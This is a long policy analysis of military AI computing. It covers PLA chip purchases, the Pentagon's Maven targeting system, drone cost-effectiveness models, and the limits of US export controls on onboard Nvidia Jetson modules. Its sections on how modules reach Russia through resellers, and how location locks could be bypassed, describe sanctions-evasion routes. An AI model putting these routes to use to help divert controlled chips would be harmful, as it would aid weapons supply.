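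Some buyers had clear operational purposes. In January 2024 a cyber unit required that its new servers run hashcat, which cracks passwords by trying enormous numbers of guesses. The PLA's logistics force signed a contract worth about $2.8 million to rent accelerators by the hour. At $2 an hour each, that would pay for about 160 accelerators running continuously for a year.

### What tenders cannot show

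Tenders are evidence that somebody wanted a chip, and awards that somebody agreed to supply it, but neither proves delivery. WireScreen describes the PLA as "acquiring" the chips, but also reports failed tenders and shortages among suppliers. *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, from its sister publication The Wire China, is more careful and says the records do not indicate whether controlled chips reached the military.

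Nvidia told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", since China has more than enough chips of its own. Given the 540 records, "a few dozen" seems too low for the demand, though it could be closer to the number that arrived. Even if Nvidia is right about Chinese chips, its argument is only about who supplies the PLA, and a military that runs its intelligence software on Huawei accelerators still depends on data centres.

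Public tenders also cannot show how well the systems work or whether soldiers use them. Most of the requests in the Wish List had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think many were trials. The Emerging Technology Observatory says it cannot judge from its documents how widely the PLA uses American chips.

The largest gap is in the comparison with onboard chips, because Probasco and colleagues left out most requests for robots, autonomous vehicles and semiconductors, which they plan to cover in later work. Even a complete set of tenders would probably undercount onboard chips, because they are bought inside other products. A unit that buys 1,000 drones need not publish a separate tender for the computers inside them, and an engineer who wants a $400 Jetson can buy one from a reseller. A 474-computer cluster is much harder to buy without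 paperwork. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, a commentary on the CSET research, notes that the PLA is asking for more autonomous weapons as well as better command systems.

The tenders are therefore good evidence that many parts of the PLA want data-centre computing, but not that the PLA wants it more than onboard AI.

### How the United States uses large models

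The US military's main program for finding and choosing targets is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. It drew on 179 data sources for US forces in the Middle East in 2024. Vision models draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. An officer can select a box, compare the aircraft or missiles within reach, order a strike and watch the result without changing programs.

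Language models came later. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's Claude to classified networks. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders can now ask for a list, ranked by importance, of sites such as radar stations or missile batteries. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

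The most impressive measurement of Maven's benefits comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, in which about 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. An exercise is easier than a war, but the team was about a hundredth the size. Large language models probably contributed little, since most of these exercises took place before Claude was added to Maven. Better vision models and connected data are more likely reasons. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said staff used to spend 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it.

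The evidence for language models is thinner. CSIS cites an anonymous official who credited computer vision with a tenfold increase in targeting speed and language models with a further fivefold increase. The official worked for an agency that helps run the program, and CSIS does not describe how the gain was measured.

Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at the conference covered in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). How much computing they need depends heavily on what they do. Suppose 100,000 people each send 20 requests a day, averaging 5,000 tokens per request, to a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token. That comes to 2 × 10²¹ operations a day, which about 120 H100s could perform at a fifth of their rated speed. AI agents that work for hours might use a hundred times as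 many tokens, and the Pentagon would then need more than ten thousand H100s.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, called computing "a huge challenge" because the department cannot train models on classified data in commercial data centres. He wants Congress to pay for AI Arsenal, a program that would include government-owned data centres and computers in containers for troops near the front. The US Army is also going ahead with data centres after a call for ideas drew 200 proposals, according to *The Army wants to build a better data center* (Myers, 2026). But *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) argued in July that the budget did not match the government's ambitions.

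The Pentagon has had to change suppliers. Anthropic refused to remove contract terms that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. In September, officials expected to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Grok and ChatGPT had joined Gemini on the Pentagon's general AI portal at the end of August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). If the move went to plan, a military can replace its main language model in well under a year. Doing without such models altogether would be much harder, and every replacement comes from a company with very large data centres.

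Faster targeting also leaves less time to notice mistakes. On the first day of the Iran war, a US strike hit a girls' primary school in Minab. Reported death tolls range from 156 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. Klare writes that a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that it had entered an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the New York Times that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. A more capable model might have caught the error if someone had given it newer information and asked it to check, but more computing power alone would not have corrected the maps.

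### Precise mass

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania and a former Pentagon official, thinks cheap, accurate weapons are changing the military balance. In *Battles of Precise Mass* (2024), he argues that armies used to choose between firing many inaccurate weapons and a few accurate ones, because guidance was expensive. Commercial chips, cameras and software have made guidance cheap, so poorer states and armed groups can now launch accurate weapons in large numbers. A rich defender can run out of interceptors before the attacker runs out of drones.

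The best evidence comes from Ukraine. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a London research institute, estimated in early 2025 that small drones accounted for 60–70% of damaged and destroyed Russian equipment. The Molniya drone gave Russia basic guidance for the final approach to a target at less than a hundredth of the price of a Lancet drone. In the Red Sea, US warships have fired missiles costing about $2 million each at Houthi drones worth a small fraction of that.

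The Pentagon seems to accept at least part of this argument. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in 2026, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

If precise mass is the main source of advantage, controls on data centres would have little effect on it, because the necessary software runs on onboard chips and takes little computing to train. But cheap weapons are available to both sides. Russia and Ukraine can each destroy vehicles that cross open ground, which has made it hard for either army to advance. Precise mass may therefore favour defenders over attackers more than it favours one country over another. When both sides have similar software, the advantage probably goes to the one with the factories to build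 more drones.

Small drones also have short ranges and small warheads. They cannot sink a large warship or destroy a deep bunker, and Horowitz expects them to work alongside expensive weapons instead of replacing them.

### Tactics, training and adaptation

Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, puts much less weight on technology. In *Military Power* (2004), Biddle argued that since 1918 armies have survived modern firepower by using cover, spreading out, moving in small groups and combining infantry, armour and artillery well. These skills are difficult to learn, but they can limit the effect of new weapons. Without them, an army suffers badly even against older ones.

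Biddle applied this to Ukraine in *Back in the Trenches* (2023). Russia's tank losses there were not out of line with those of the Second World War, when Germany lost more tanks in 1943 than it had owned at the start of that year. If drones had transformed war, tank losses should have been unprecedented. Results also varied more than the technology did. Ukraine broke through thinly held Russian lines near Kharkiv in September 2022, then struggled in the summer of 2023 against deep, well-prepared defences in Zaporizhzhia. Both sides' equipment changed between these offensives, but the depth of the defences explains the difference in results better.

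The Iran war fits this view too. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still striking US forces and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz in late November. Former officials thought the AI had mostly worked as intended. Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, said leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". However, this is a failure of strategy, and Biddle's theory is mainly about how armies fight on the ground. The war therefore shows that fast targeting was not enough, but it doesn't show that better tactics would have been enough.

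Biddle's argument can still hold even if small drones became far more important after 2023, as Watling and Reynolds' estimate suggests. Artillery did most of the killing in the First World War, yet the front barely moved for years until armies learned new ways to attack.

Onboard AI poses a more difficult problem for Biddle's argument because it can replace some training. If software lets a beginner perform like an expert after a day's practice, technology has supplied a skill that used to take months to learn. But it has not supplied the skill needed to coordinate an attack by three brigades. The race to retrain models against new decoys is also a form of adaptation that Biddle would recognise.

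### A lead in frontier models

Other writers expect the decisive advantage to come from the most capable AI models. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that once AI can do research better than people, millions of copies could compress decades of military progress into a few years. He argues that the leading state could then design new weapons, disable enemy networks and perhaps find hidden nuclear forces. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition perhaps 20 or 30 years ahead in technology destroyed about 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost about 30.

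On this view, data centres matter far more than drones, and restricting data centres would affect the greatest source of military power. A lead in large models would also bring good onboard software, because the same AI could write better guidance code, design better chips and train small models through distillation.

Present systems offer some evidence that the advantage comes from larger computers. Maven already lets a few people do work that used to take thousands. Chinese strategists believe AI could help the PLA close the gap with the United States, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. PLA units are asking for the best Chinese models instead of settling for small ones.

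*Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) challenged the Gulf War comparison long before Aschenbrenner made it. Biddle used computer simulations of a tank battle from that war and found that American technology alone could not explain the low American losses. Iraqi troops had dug poor positions and posted too few lookouts. When Biddle corrected these mistakes in the simulation, American losses rose sharply even with the same equipment. A large lead in technology may therefore be decisive only against an opponent who makes serious errors. However, a lead that included knowledge of the enemy's plans and control of its networks could cause such errors.

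A country can also lead in AI models without leading in their military use. Probasco and colleagues conclude that the United States could have the best models and still fall behind China in deploying AI. Weaker states can use frontier models without their own data centres if they can get access to someone else's. An Iran-linked user tried to use Claude to target US naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

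The Iran war is limited evidence against Aschenbrenner's argument because it did not test the kind of AI he describes. Language models helped officers sort targets for existing weapons, but they did not invent new weapons or disable Iran's armed forces by hacking their computers. The case for frontier models depends mostly on what future models will do, and recent progress has been too fast for one war to be a good reason to dismiss it. But a new weapon needs testing, factories and trained crews before it can change a battle, which would slow down whoever leads in AI.

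### A simple model of targets hit

A short formula helps to show when onboard AI is worth more than extra weapons:

Targets hit = weapons launched × share that arrive × hit rate of those that arrive

Watling and Reynolds estimated that 60–80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their targets. If 30% arrive and 40% of those hit, the overall success rate is 12%, within the range that operators described to CSIS. The table shows what a unit could do with $400,000. All hit rates are illustrative.

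| Drone | Price | Launched | Share that arrive | Hit rate | Targets hit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $400 | 1,000 | 30% | 40% | 120 |
| With a $100 guidance module | $500 | 800 | 30% | 80% | 192 |
| With a $400 guidance module | $800 | 500 | 30% | 80% | 120 |
| With $200 of guidance and navigation equipment | $600 | 667 | 60% | 80% | 320 |
| With the $100 module, after the enemy adapts | $500 | 800 | 30% | 48% | 115 |

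A module is worth buying if it raises a drone's success rate by a larger factor than it raises the drone's price. The $100 module makes each drone 25% more expensive and doubles its success rate, so the unit hits 60% more targets for the same money. The $400 module also doubles the success rate, but it doubles the drone's price too, so the unit hits no more targets for the same money than it would without the module.

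An onboard chip is easier to justify on an expensive weapon. A $400 chip adds less than 1% to the price of a $50,000 Lancet, so even a slight improvement in performance is worth the cost. But if a weapon already hits its target 90% of the time, perfect software could increase hits by only 11%. A state with such weapons has to buy more of them to get a large increase in hits.

The formula also limits how much terminal guidance can help. If only 30% of drones arrive, the success rate cannot exceed 30%, however good the software is. Navigation that works under jamming raises this limit by letting more drones arrive, which is why the drone with both functions does best in the table.

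In the last row, the enemy has used decoys and smoke to cut the guided drone's hit rate to 48%. Buying the module is now slightly worse than spending the same money on more drones without it. The formula includes both Biddle's point about adaptation and Horowitz's about numbers, and which matters more can change within weeks.

Watling and Reynolds found that most FPV drones that hit armoured vehicles did not destroy them. If it takes three hits to destroy a tank, the 192 hits in the table would destroy 64 tanks. A bigger warhead could reduce the number of hits needed, and so could software that aims at thin armour.

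### When parts, people or targets run short

The table assumes that money is the only limit. If the unit also had only 500 warheads, it would hit 60 targets with basic drones and have half its budget left. With the $400 module it would hit 120. The module gained nothing in the table, but here it doubles the number of targets hit because each hit takes fewer warheads. Better chips are therefore worth more when explosives are scarce.

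Such shortages are realistic. The United States stopped making TNT in the 1980s and ordered a new plant only in 2024. Two million drones with 1.5 kg of explosive each would need 3,000 tonnes, about as much as 280,000 large artillery shells. An army that uses both must decide where the explosive is most effective.

Drone production also depends on motors and batteries. A quadcopter has four motors, so a country that builds two million quadcopters needs eight million motors. China makes most of the world's small electric motors, the magnets inside them and the lithium cells that power them. In a long war, China could restrict those exports or outproduce an opponent that has better software. Battery power is rarely a reason to leave out an onboard chip. If an attack drone with a heavy warhead draws 500 W, adding a 25 W computer shortens its flight by about 5%.

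Onboard AI can help more with a shortage of operators. Suppose a unit has ten crews that can each fly 50 missions a month, launching one drone per mission. It can launch 500 drones a month, however many it owns. If software lets each crew launch three drones at a time, the number rises to 1,500, provided there are enough drones and warheads. Autonomy does not increase the number of weapons launched as directly when the shortage is of something else. An army with few trained pilots therefore has a reason to accept software that performs worse than its best pilots.

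An army also has to find targets worth hitting. If a unit can hit 192 vehicles a month but its staff locate only 150, better guidance will save drones without destroying more vehicles. Destroying more would require improving reconnaissance and the larger computers that analyse it. If the staff locate 1,000 vehicles and the unit can hit only 120, a bigger data centre would mostly add targets that the unit cannot hit. Onboard and data-centre AI therefore make each other more valuable, and an army gains most from whichever it lacks.

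O'Connor writes that by July the head of US Central Command had reportedly told the White House that the designated targets in Iran "had been mostly exhausted". Faster software had found and ranked thousands of targets, but striking them had not ended the war.

The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, is now more concerned about supplies. Harper reports that at the September conference, Stanley asked whether US supply chains could support strikes at that pace for months or years, and called this a challenge. Stanley's office wants to connect data from factories, suppliers and military stores so that planners can prepare for wars of 90, 120 or 180 days. That is a job for large computers, and it could determine how many weapons are available to fit with onboard chips.

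## Do export controls reach onboard chips?

The US limits on AI chip speed do not cover the Jetson modules that investigators have found in Russian weapons. An Orin NX scores about 630 on the official measure, and the lowest limit, which applies to data-centre chips, is 1,600. Other US rules forbid selling the module to Russia or to China's armed forces, but those rules depend on who the buyer is, and traders have evaded them well enough to keep Russia supplied.

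### The speed limits

The limits are in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Department's list of controlled goods. A rule of October 2023, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), replaced an earlier four-part test with two simpler paragraphs, .a and .b. They use two measurements:

Total processing performance (TPP) = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length

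Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres

Data sheets already count each multiply-and-add step as two operations, so a chip's TPP is its dense TOPS multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip works at several precisions, the exporter must use the one that gives the highest TPP. The density test covers small, efficient chips that fall below the main performance limit but could be linked in larger numbers.

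| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

A note to the entry exempts any chip below 4,800 that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, so 4,800 is the only limit that applies to onboard chips.

| Chip | Dense trillions of operations per second × bits | TPP | Over its limit? |
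|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano 8GB | 33 × 8 | 264 | No |
| Jetson Orin NX 16GB | 78.5 × 8 | 628 | No |
| Jetson AGX Orin Industrial | 124 × 8 | 992 | No |
| Jetson Thor T3000 | 432 × 4 | about 1,730 | No |
| Jetson Thor T5000 | 1,035 × 4 | 4,140 | No |
| RTX 4090 (gaming card) | 661 × 8 | about 5,290 | Yes |
| H100 | 1,979 × 8 | 15,832 | Yes |

The Orin NX row uses the 16 GB version because *NVIDIA Responds After AI Chip Found Inside Russian Stealth Missile* (Leong, 2026) reports that the marking on the chip from Russia's S-71 missile matches that version. The table uses the module's dense speed, which is half the advertised sparse speed of 157 TOPS. The sparse speed would give a TPP of only 1,256, so using it would not change the answer.

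The Orin NX would pass every test even without the exemption for chips outside data centres. The exemption matters a great deal for the Thor T5000, which has a performance score of 4,140 and would need a licence for China if Nvidia sold it for data centres, whatever the size of the chip. A successor 16% faster would lose the exemption.

Nvidia could then sell a slightly weaker chip that falls under the limit, as it has already done with gaming cards. The RTX 4090, which can train a drone's vehicle detector overnight, is over the limit. The RTX 4090 D, Nvidia's version for China, has 11% fewer cores and is just under it.

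### The 2026 changes

The US Commerce Department changed the rules for large chips twice in 2026, first relaxing them in January. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of sales to China for chips with a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, and a maker may ship at most half as many to China as it ships to American customers.

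The second rule tightened controls from 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. That is about 760 H100s. Around 19,000 Jetson Orin NX modules would have the same combined TPP, but they would not count because the rule applies only to chips under 3A090 and related entries.

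A less noticed part of the November rule could affect onboard chips that Chinese companies design. Since 2025, a chipmaker such as TSMC has had to presume that an advanced chip is a controlled data-centre chip unless US officials have approved or authorised its designer. Another way to overcome the presumption was to confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Nvidia's Orin has 17 billion, so a Chinese rival with a similar number could qualify. Morrison Foerster reports that the new rule narrows these options according to where the designer or its parent company has its headquarters. If Chinese designers lose the transistor option, Taiwanese chipmakers may need licences to make even fairly ordinary robot and car chips for them.

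### Controls on the buyer

A different entry, 3A991, covers processors that perform at least 8 trillion operations a second. This includes the Orin NX, which performs about ten times as many. Modules with built-in encryption may belong in a similar entry for mass-market products. These entries carry light controls, and an American company needs no licence to sell such goods to an ordinary Chinese business. It needs one if it knows, or has good reason to know, that the buyer is military or will use the chip for military purposes.

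Restrictions on Russia are much broader. Since April 2022, exporters have needed a licence to send Russia anything on the control list, including lightly controlled goods, and officials refuse nearly all applications. The rule also covers many foreign-made products that depend on American technology, so it can apply to a module made in Asia and resold from Hong Kong.

The table compares the same two chips for different buyers.

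| Buyer | Orin NX | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| German robot maker | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysian electronics trader | No licence | Licence since November 2026 |
| Chinese robot maker | No licence | Licence, with case-by-case review if the sale meets the January conditions |
| Chinese army research institute | Licence, which officials normally refuse | Licence, which officials normally refuse |
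| Any company in Russia | Licence, which officials normally refuse | Licence, which officials normally refuse |

Whether the Orin NX needs an export licence depends only on the buyer. The buyer matters for large chips too, because their licence rule applies to Chinese companies wherever they operate, according to guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). But selling a large chip to a harmless civilian buyer in China also requires a licence, which gives officials a chance to review the sale before it happens.

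Shilov (2026) writes in *Nvidia Jetson chip found in Russian cruise missile, Ukraine claims* that AI accelerators are export controlled but hardware for running models locally is not. This is a fair summary of the rules for sales to Chinese civilian companies, but not for sales to Russia.

The United States, the European Union, Britain and Japan also share a Common High Priority List of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. It has 50 customs codes, including four for integrated circuits in the top tier. Banks, customs officers and exporters use the list to decide which shipments to check. The codes barely distinguish chips by speed. One covers "processors and controllers", which can include both AI processors and the chips that run washing machines. A trader can also describe a complete module as a computer part and send it under another code.

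### How a module gets to Russia

Nvidia stopped selling directly to Russia in March 2022. A module can still get there through a series of sales in which only the last is clearly illegal under US law. Nvidia sells the module to a distributor, which sells it to a Chinese electronics company. That company sells a finished computer containing the module to a trader, who ships it to Russia. By then the module may have had two or three owners that Nvidia has never dealt with.

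The Chinese company often adds a carrier board. A Jetson module has no ordinary sockets, so it needs a board that supplies power and connects it to a camera or flight controller. The Leetop computer in Russia's V2U drone is one such product. *Nvidia AI Computers Keep Turning Up in Russian Drones and Missiles* (Jackson, 2026) notes that the chip's designer often has no connection to the company that sells the finished device to a military buyer. Shipping papers may also list the finished computer under only the board maker's name, which makes it harder to find in customs data.

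Hong Kong is one of the better-documented routes into Russia. Jackson cites a Reuters report, based on customs data from the non-profit C4ADS, that about $17.6 million of Nvidia goods entered Russia through Hong Kong shippers between August and December 2023. They included Jetson TX2 systems, an older type that Ukraine had already found in drones. The total covers all kinds of Nvidia goods, so it doesn't show how many were onboard modules.

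Russia does not need to import very many modules. At their highest reported launch rate, V2U drones would use 1,500 modules a month, which would cost about $1.5 million at the current bulk price of an Orin NX. The Hong Kong shipments alone averaged $3.5 million a month.

A wider investigation by the Finnish broadcaster Yle found at least $108 million of Nvidia hardware in Russian customs records since February 2022. More than 300 companies sold it, according to TechSpot's *At least $108 million in Nvidia hardware has reached Russia* (2026). Nearly 80 of them have appeared on US or EU sanctions lists. But most of the 300 appear in the records only once, and blacklisting a company achieves very little if it disappears after one shipment.

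The true total is probably much higher. TechSpot also describes an Indian pharmaceutical company that shipped 1,111 Dell servers to Russia in five months, for about $300 million, with 998 of them recorded as containing H100s. Customs records may have listed the servers as Dell products, which would explain how one company's shipments could exceed Yle's total for all Nvidia goods. At about $270,000 each, the 998 servers probably held eight H100s apiece, or nearly 8,000 in total. Strict export controls based on chip speed did not keep H100s out of Russia either.

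Ukraine's public database of weapon components had 6,377 records in November 2026, nine of them for Nvidia parts. As Jackson warns, the database records types of component, not numbers of weapons, so a single record could represent one drone or a thousand.

### Nvidia's responses

In July 2025, after Ukraine reported finding an Nvidia Jetson module in a Shahed drone, Nvidia told TechSpot that it sold the modules to students, developers and start-ups. It promised to cut off any distributor it found violating US export controls.

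Nvidia's August 2026 statement about the S-71 missile was more defensive. The company said the modules "are not available in Russia and are not designed for military purposes", according to YAC News' *Nvidia chips and Israeli technology reach Russian weapons via China* (2026). It added that resellers sell used modules and that it cannot track products after sale, though it would act if it found a customer had broken the rules.

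Used modules may explain some cases, but the missile's chip seems to date from March 2025, according to ifeng's *俄巡航导弹惊现AI芯片！英伟达回应* (2026). That would make it at most 17 months old when Ukraine announced the find. Someone could have bought it, used it and resold it in that time, but it seems at least as likely that a reseller sold it new.

Nvidia cannot follow a $999 module through three resales, but it could do more at the first sale, for example by asking a distributor why a small trading company wants 500 modules. Nvidia did not respond when Yle asked how it keeps its products out of Russia.

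### Enforcement, prices and delays

US enforcement has been light compared with the size of the trade. Since January 2025, Commerce has fined six firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia, according to YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). YAC News, an advocacy outlet strongly critical of the administration, also reports that as of late November 2026 Commerce had added no company to its main blacklist, the Entity List, for over a year.

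A listed company can evade a blacklist more easily if it can trade through a subsidiary. The US Commerce Department had written a rule to cover affiliates of listed companies, but its Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended the rule for a year. The suspension was to end on 9 November 2026 unless officials extended it.

Sanctions make goods more expensive for Russia. Researchers at the Bank of Finland found that the prices of export-controlled goods that China sold to Russia rose by an average of 87% between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% for similar Chinese goods sold elsewhere. Some of Russia's extra spending therefore went to higher prices rather than more goods. For example, the value of China's ball-bearing exports to Russia rose by 76%, while the quantity fell by 13%.

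No comparable public figure exists for Jetsons. If the same 87% increase applied, a $999 module would cost about $1,870. That would add less than 2% to the price of a Lancet, but it would give Russia a good reason to use a simpler chip in drones as cheap as the Molniya, or to put AI in fewer of them.

The delays appear to be short. YAC News reports that a Geran-4 drone shot down near Kyiv contained American chips marked March 2026. The drone was shot down at most about eight months after the chips were made, including the time taken to build and launch it. One drone cannot show how long shipments usually take, and other parts may take much longer to arrive.

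### What Russia could use instead

Many other chips could replace a Jetson. The table's last column gives the estimated distance at which each one could recognise a truck if an Orin NX can do it at 1 km. The computation needed for detection grows in proportion to the number of pixels, so a chip with a quarter of the speed can handle half the resolution in each direction and recognises the truck at half the distance. The estimate assumes that the camera is good enough, that the software is equally efficient on every chip and that the advertised speeds are for dense arithmetic.

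| Chip or board | Maker | Advertised 8-bit TOPS | Recognition distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RK3588 | Rockchip, China | 6 | 280 m |
| Atlas 200 | Huawei, China | 22 | 530 m |
| Hailo-8 | Hailo, Israel | 26 | 580 m |
| QCS8550 | Qualcomm, United States | 48 | 780 m |
| RDK S100 | D-Robotics, China | 80 | 1,000 m |
| Journey 5 | Horizon Robotics, China | 128 | 1,280 m |

If Russia could get only chips like the RK3588, its drones would have to come much closer before they could recognise a target, and many would be within range of jammers and guns by then. But the table also lists two Chinese products that roughly match or beat the Orin NX. One of them, the RDK S100, went on sale in 2025 for about 2,800 yuan ($390), well below the Orin NX's current price.

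Phones are another source of onboard chips, since the QCS8550 belongs to the same family as the processors in expensive Android phones. A phone also contains a camera, a battery, motion sensors and satellite navigation. A drone maker would have to adapt the software and might get less speed than the chip's rating suggests. But shops sell over a billion phones a year, and no export authority could plausibly check the buyers for links to drone factories.

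Well over a dozen companies in the United States, China, Taiwan, Israel and Europe sell suitable chips. Far fewer factories make them, since TSMC and Samsung manufacture many of the best designs, so the November rule on chip factories could matter more than a ban on one company's modules.

Even so, onboard chips do not need the newest manufacturing process. The Journey 5 uses a 16-nanometre process, and the Huawei chip in the Atlas 200 uses a 12-nanometre one. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, has been able to make 14-nanometre chips since 2019 and can now make 7-nanometre ones. Chinese designers could therefore move production to SMIC, though they would have to redesign their chips and compete for its limited capacity. Russia's own factories have only reached about 90 nanometres, so Russia would still depend on China.

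Russian engineers probably keep choosing Nvidia over the alternatives because of software. Most developers train models with Nvidia's tools, and a detector that works on an Nvidia card in an office needs little change to run on a Jetson. Moving it to a Rockchip or Huawei chip means converting the model, replacing operations that the new chip does not support, and testing the accuracy again, which might take a good team a few weeks. The steady use of Jetsons shows that Russia prefers them and can still get them, but not that it could not replace them.

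### Pending US bills

The Chip Security Act is the most prominent proposal to stop smuggling. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025), and Congress is considering it for the annual defence bill. The Act would require exporters to protect advanced chips with a "security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose between on-site inspections and location signals, and would have up to a year to impose the first requirements, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026).

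The bill would not cover today's Jetson modules. The Senate text published by govinfo applies to chips under entry 3A090 or its companion 3A001.z, and a draft at the House Rules Committee adds computers under two related entries. The Orin and Thor modules fall under none of these entries. The House draft would also let the Commerce Secretary narrow the law to products marketed for AI data centres, which could exclude a future, faster Thor.

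Two other bills start from similar definitions. The AI Overwatch Act, in a text published by Punchbowl News, covers chips under 3A090 and related entries, and functionally equivalent chips. The GAIN AI Act, from the Senate Banking Committee, includes chips whose memory and interconnect bandwidth total at least 1,700 GB/s. An Orin NX has 102 GB/s of memory bandwidth and a Thor has 273 GB/s.

### Could the controls cover small chips?

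There is a reasonable case for widening the controls. Russian designers clearly like Jetsons, only one American company makes them, and switching to another chip would slow Russia down in the middle of a war. Even a delay of a few months could matter when each side retrains its software every few weeks. Requiring a licence for large orders would also make distributors ask questions before a sale rather than after a missile strike.

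Lowering the speed limit would be the simplest change, but it would cover too many consumer products. A TPP limit of 600 would cover the Orin NX, but also Sony's PlayStation 5 Pro, which has a TPP of 2,400, based on Sony's figure of 300 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A limit low enough to cover the RK3588, which has a TPP of 48, would also cover most new high-end phones.

Commerce could instead write a rule for robot computers alone, but the number of sales would make it hard to run. ifeng reports that Nvidia sells hundreds of thousands of Orin NX modules a year, perhaps millions, mostly for uses such as factory inspection, farming and teaching. If 300,000 went abroad in orders of 20, officials would have 15,000 licence applications to read. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its January rule on H200-class chips to add about 100 applications a year. A rule limited to orders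 of several hundred modules would be easier to run, but smugglers could avoid it by splitting their orders.

Location checks would suit small modules even less. In a typical design, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,000 km away. Nvidia privately told Representative Bill Foster that it could build the mechanisms in the Chip Security Act, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called them "potentially infeasible".

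Those discussions were about accelerators in data centres, which have a permanent network connection. A Jetson may spend months in a box and then fly once in a drone that has no antenna. It would never answer the server, but neither would thousands of modules in legitimate use in tractors and warehouse robots, so a missing reply would not show misuse. The check would stop the drone only if the module locked itself after, say, 90 days without contact. A trader in China could get around that by connecting each module just before shipping it, which would give the drone maker 90 days to use it.

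A remote lock would also create a security risk, because someone who broke into the system might be able to disable robots in hospitals and factories. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* raises a similar worry about large chips. Foreign customers who disliked the lock could buy a Chinese board instead, and Nvidia would lose the sale and any chance of learning where its modules go.

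Tracing serial numbers would be cheaper than requiring a licence or a lock for every module, including those in students' robots. If Nvidia and its distributors recorded which customer received each module, Ukrainian investigators could send them the number from a wreck, and Nvidia could find the first buyer and cut it off. This would make repeated bulk purchases riskier, but it would not stop the first shipment. It would also fail if smugglers scraped off the markings and wiped the memory, or if the first buyer had resold a used module in good faith.

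## What would verification built around data centres see?

Verification built around data centres could detect large training runs and mass use of large models, but it would miss nearly all the computing inside drones, missiles and vehicles. A fleet of 10,000 drones with good onboard chips has a combined nominal computing speed 25 times the maximum that one draft treaty would leave unmonitored. But the chips are scattered, mostly switched off and unable to work together, so they produce few of the signals that reveal a data centre.

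### What each proposal counts

In a working paper from the research institute RAND, Baker and colleagues set a limit based on both computing power and time, at thousands of high-end chips used for months. Chips spread over many sites count as one cluster if a single organisation controls them, which could matter for an army with a very large drone fleet. They add that a higher limit, such as hundreds of thousands of chips, might be more practical because leading developers were already working near that scale in early 2025.

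States might want to verify a limit on frontier models specialised for military purposes. Inspectors could look for weapons data in the training set. But even with the largest models, a verifier might be able to confirm only that most of the data, say 90%, followed the rule. A developer could train on the rest with too little computing to be detected, and a set of drone footage could easily fit in the unverified portion.

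The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bases its limit on hardware, and that limit is far lower. States would have to register every "covered chip cluster" and keep it in a declared facility. A cluster is covered if its AI chips together exceed 16 H100s in speed (a total processing performance, or TPP, above 253,184) or in memory (more than 1,280 GB). Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, their machines exchange more than 25 gigabits a second, or they work on a task together. The draft's definition of an AI chip includes graphics processors, the AI units found in phones and robot computers, and other hardware that people could repurpose. A Jetson module fits that definition, although the draft leaves the exact wording to a later annex.

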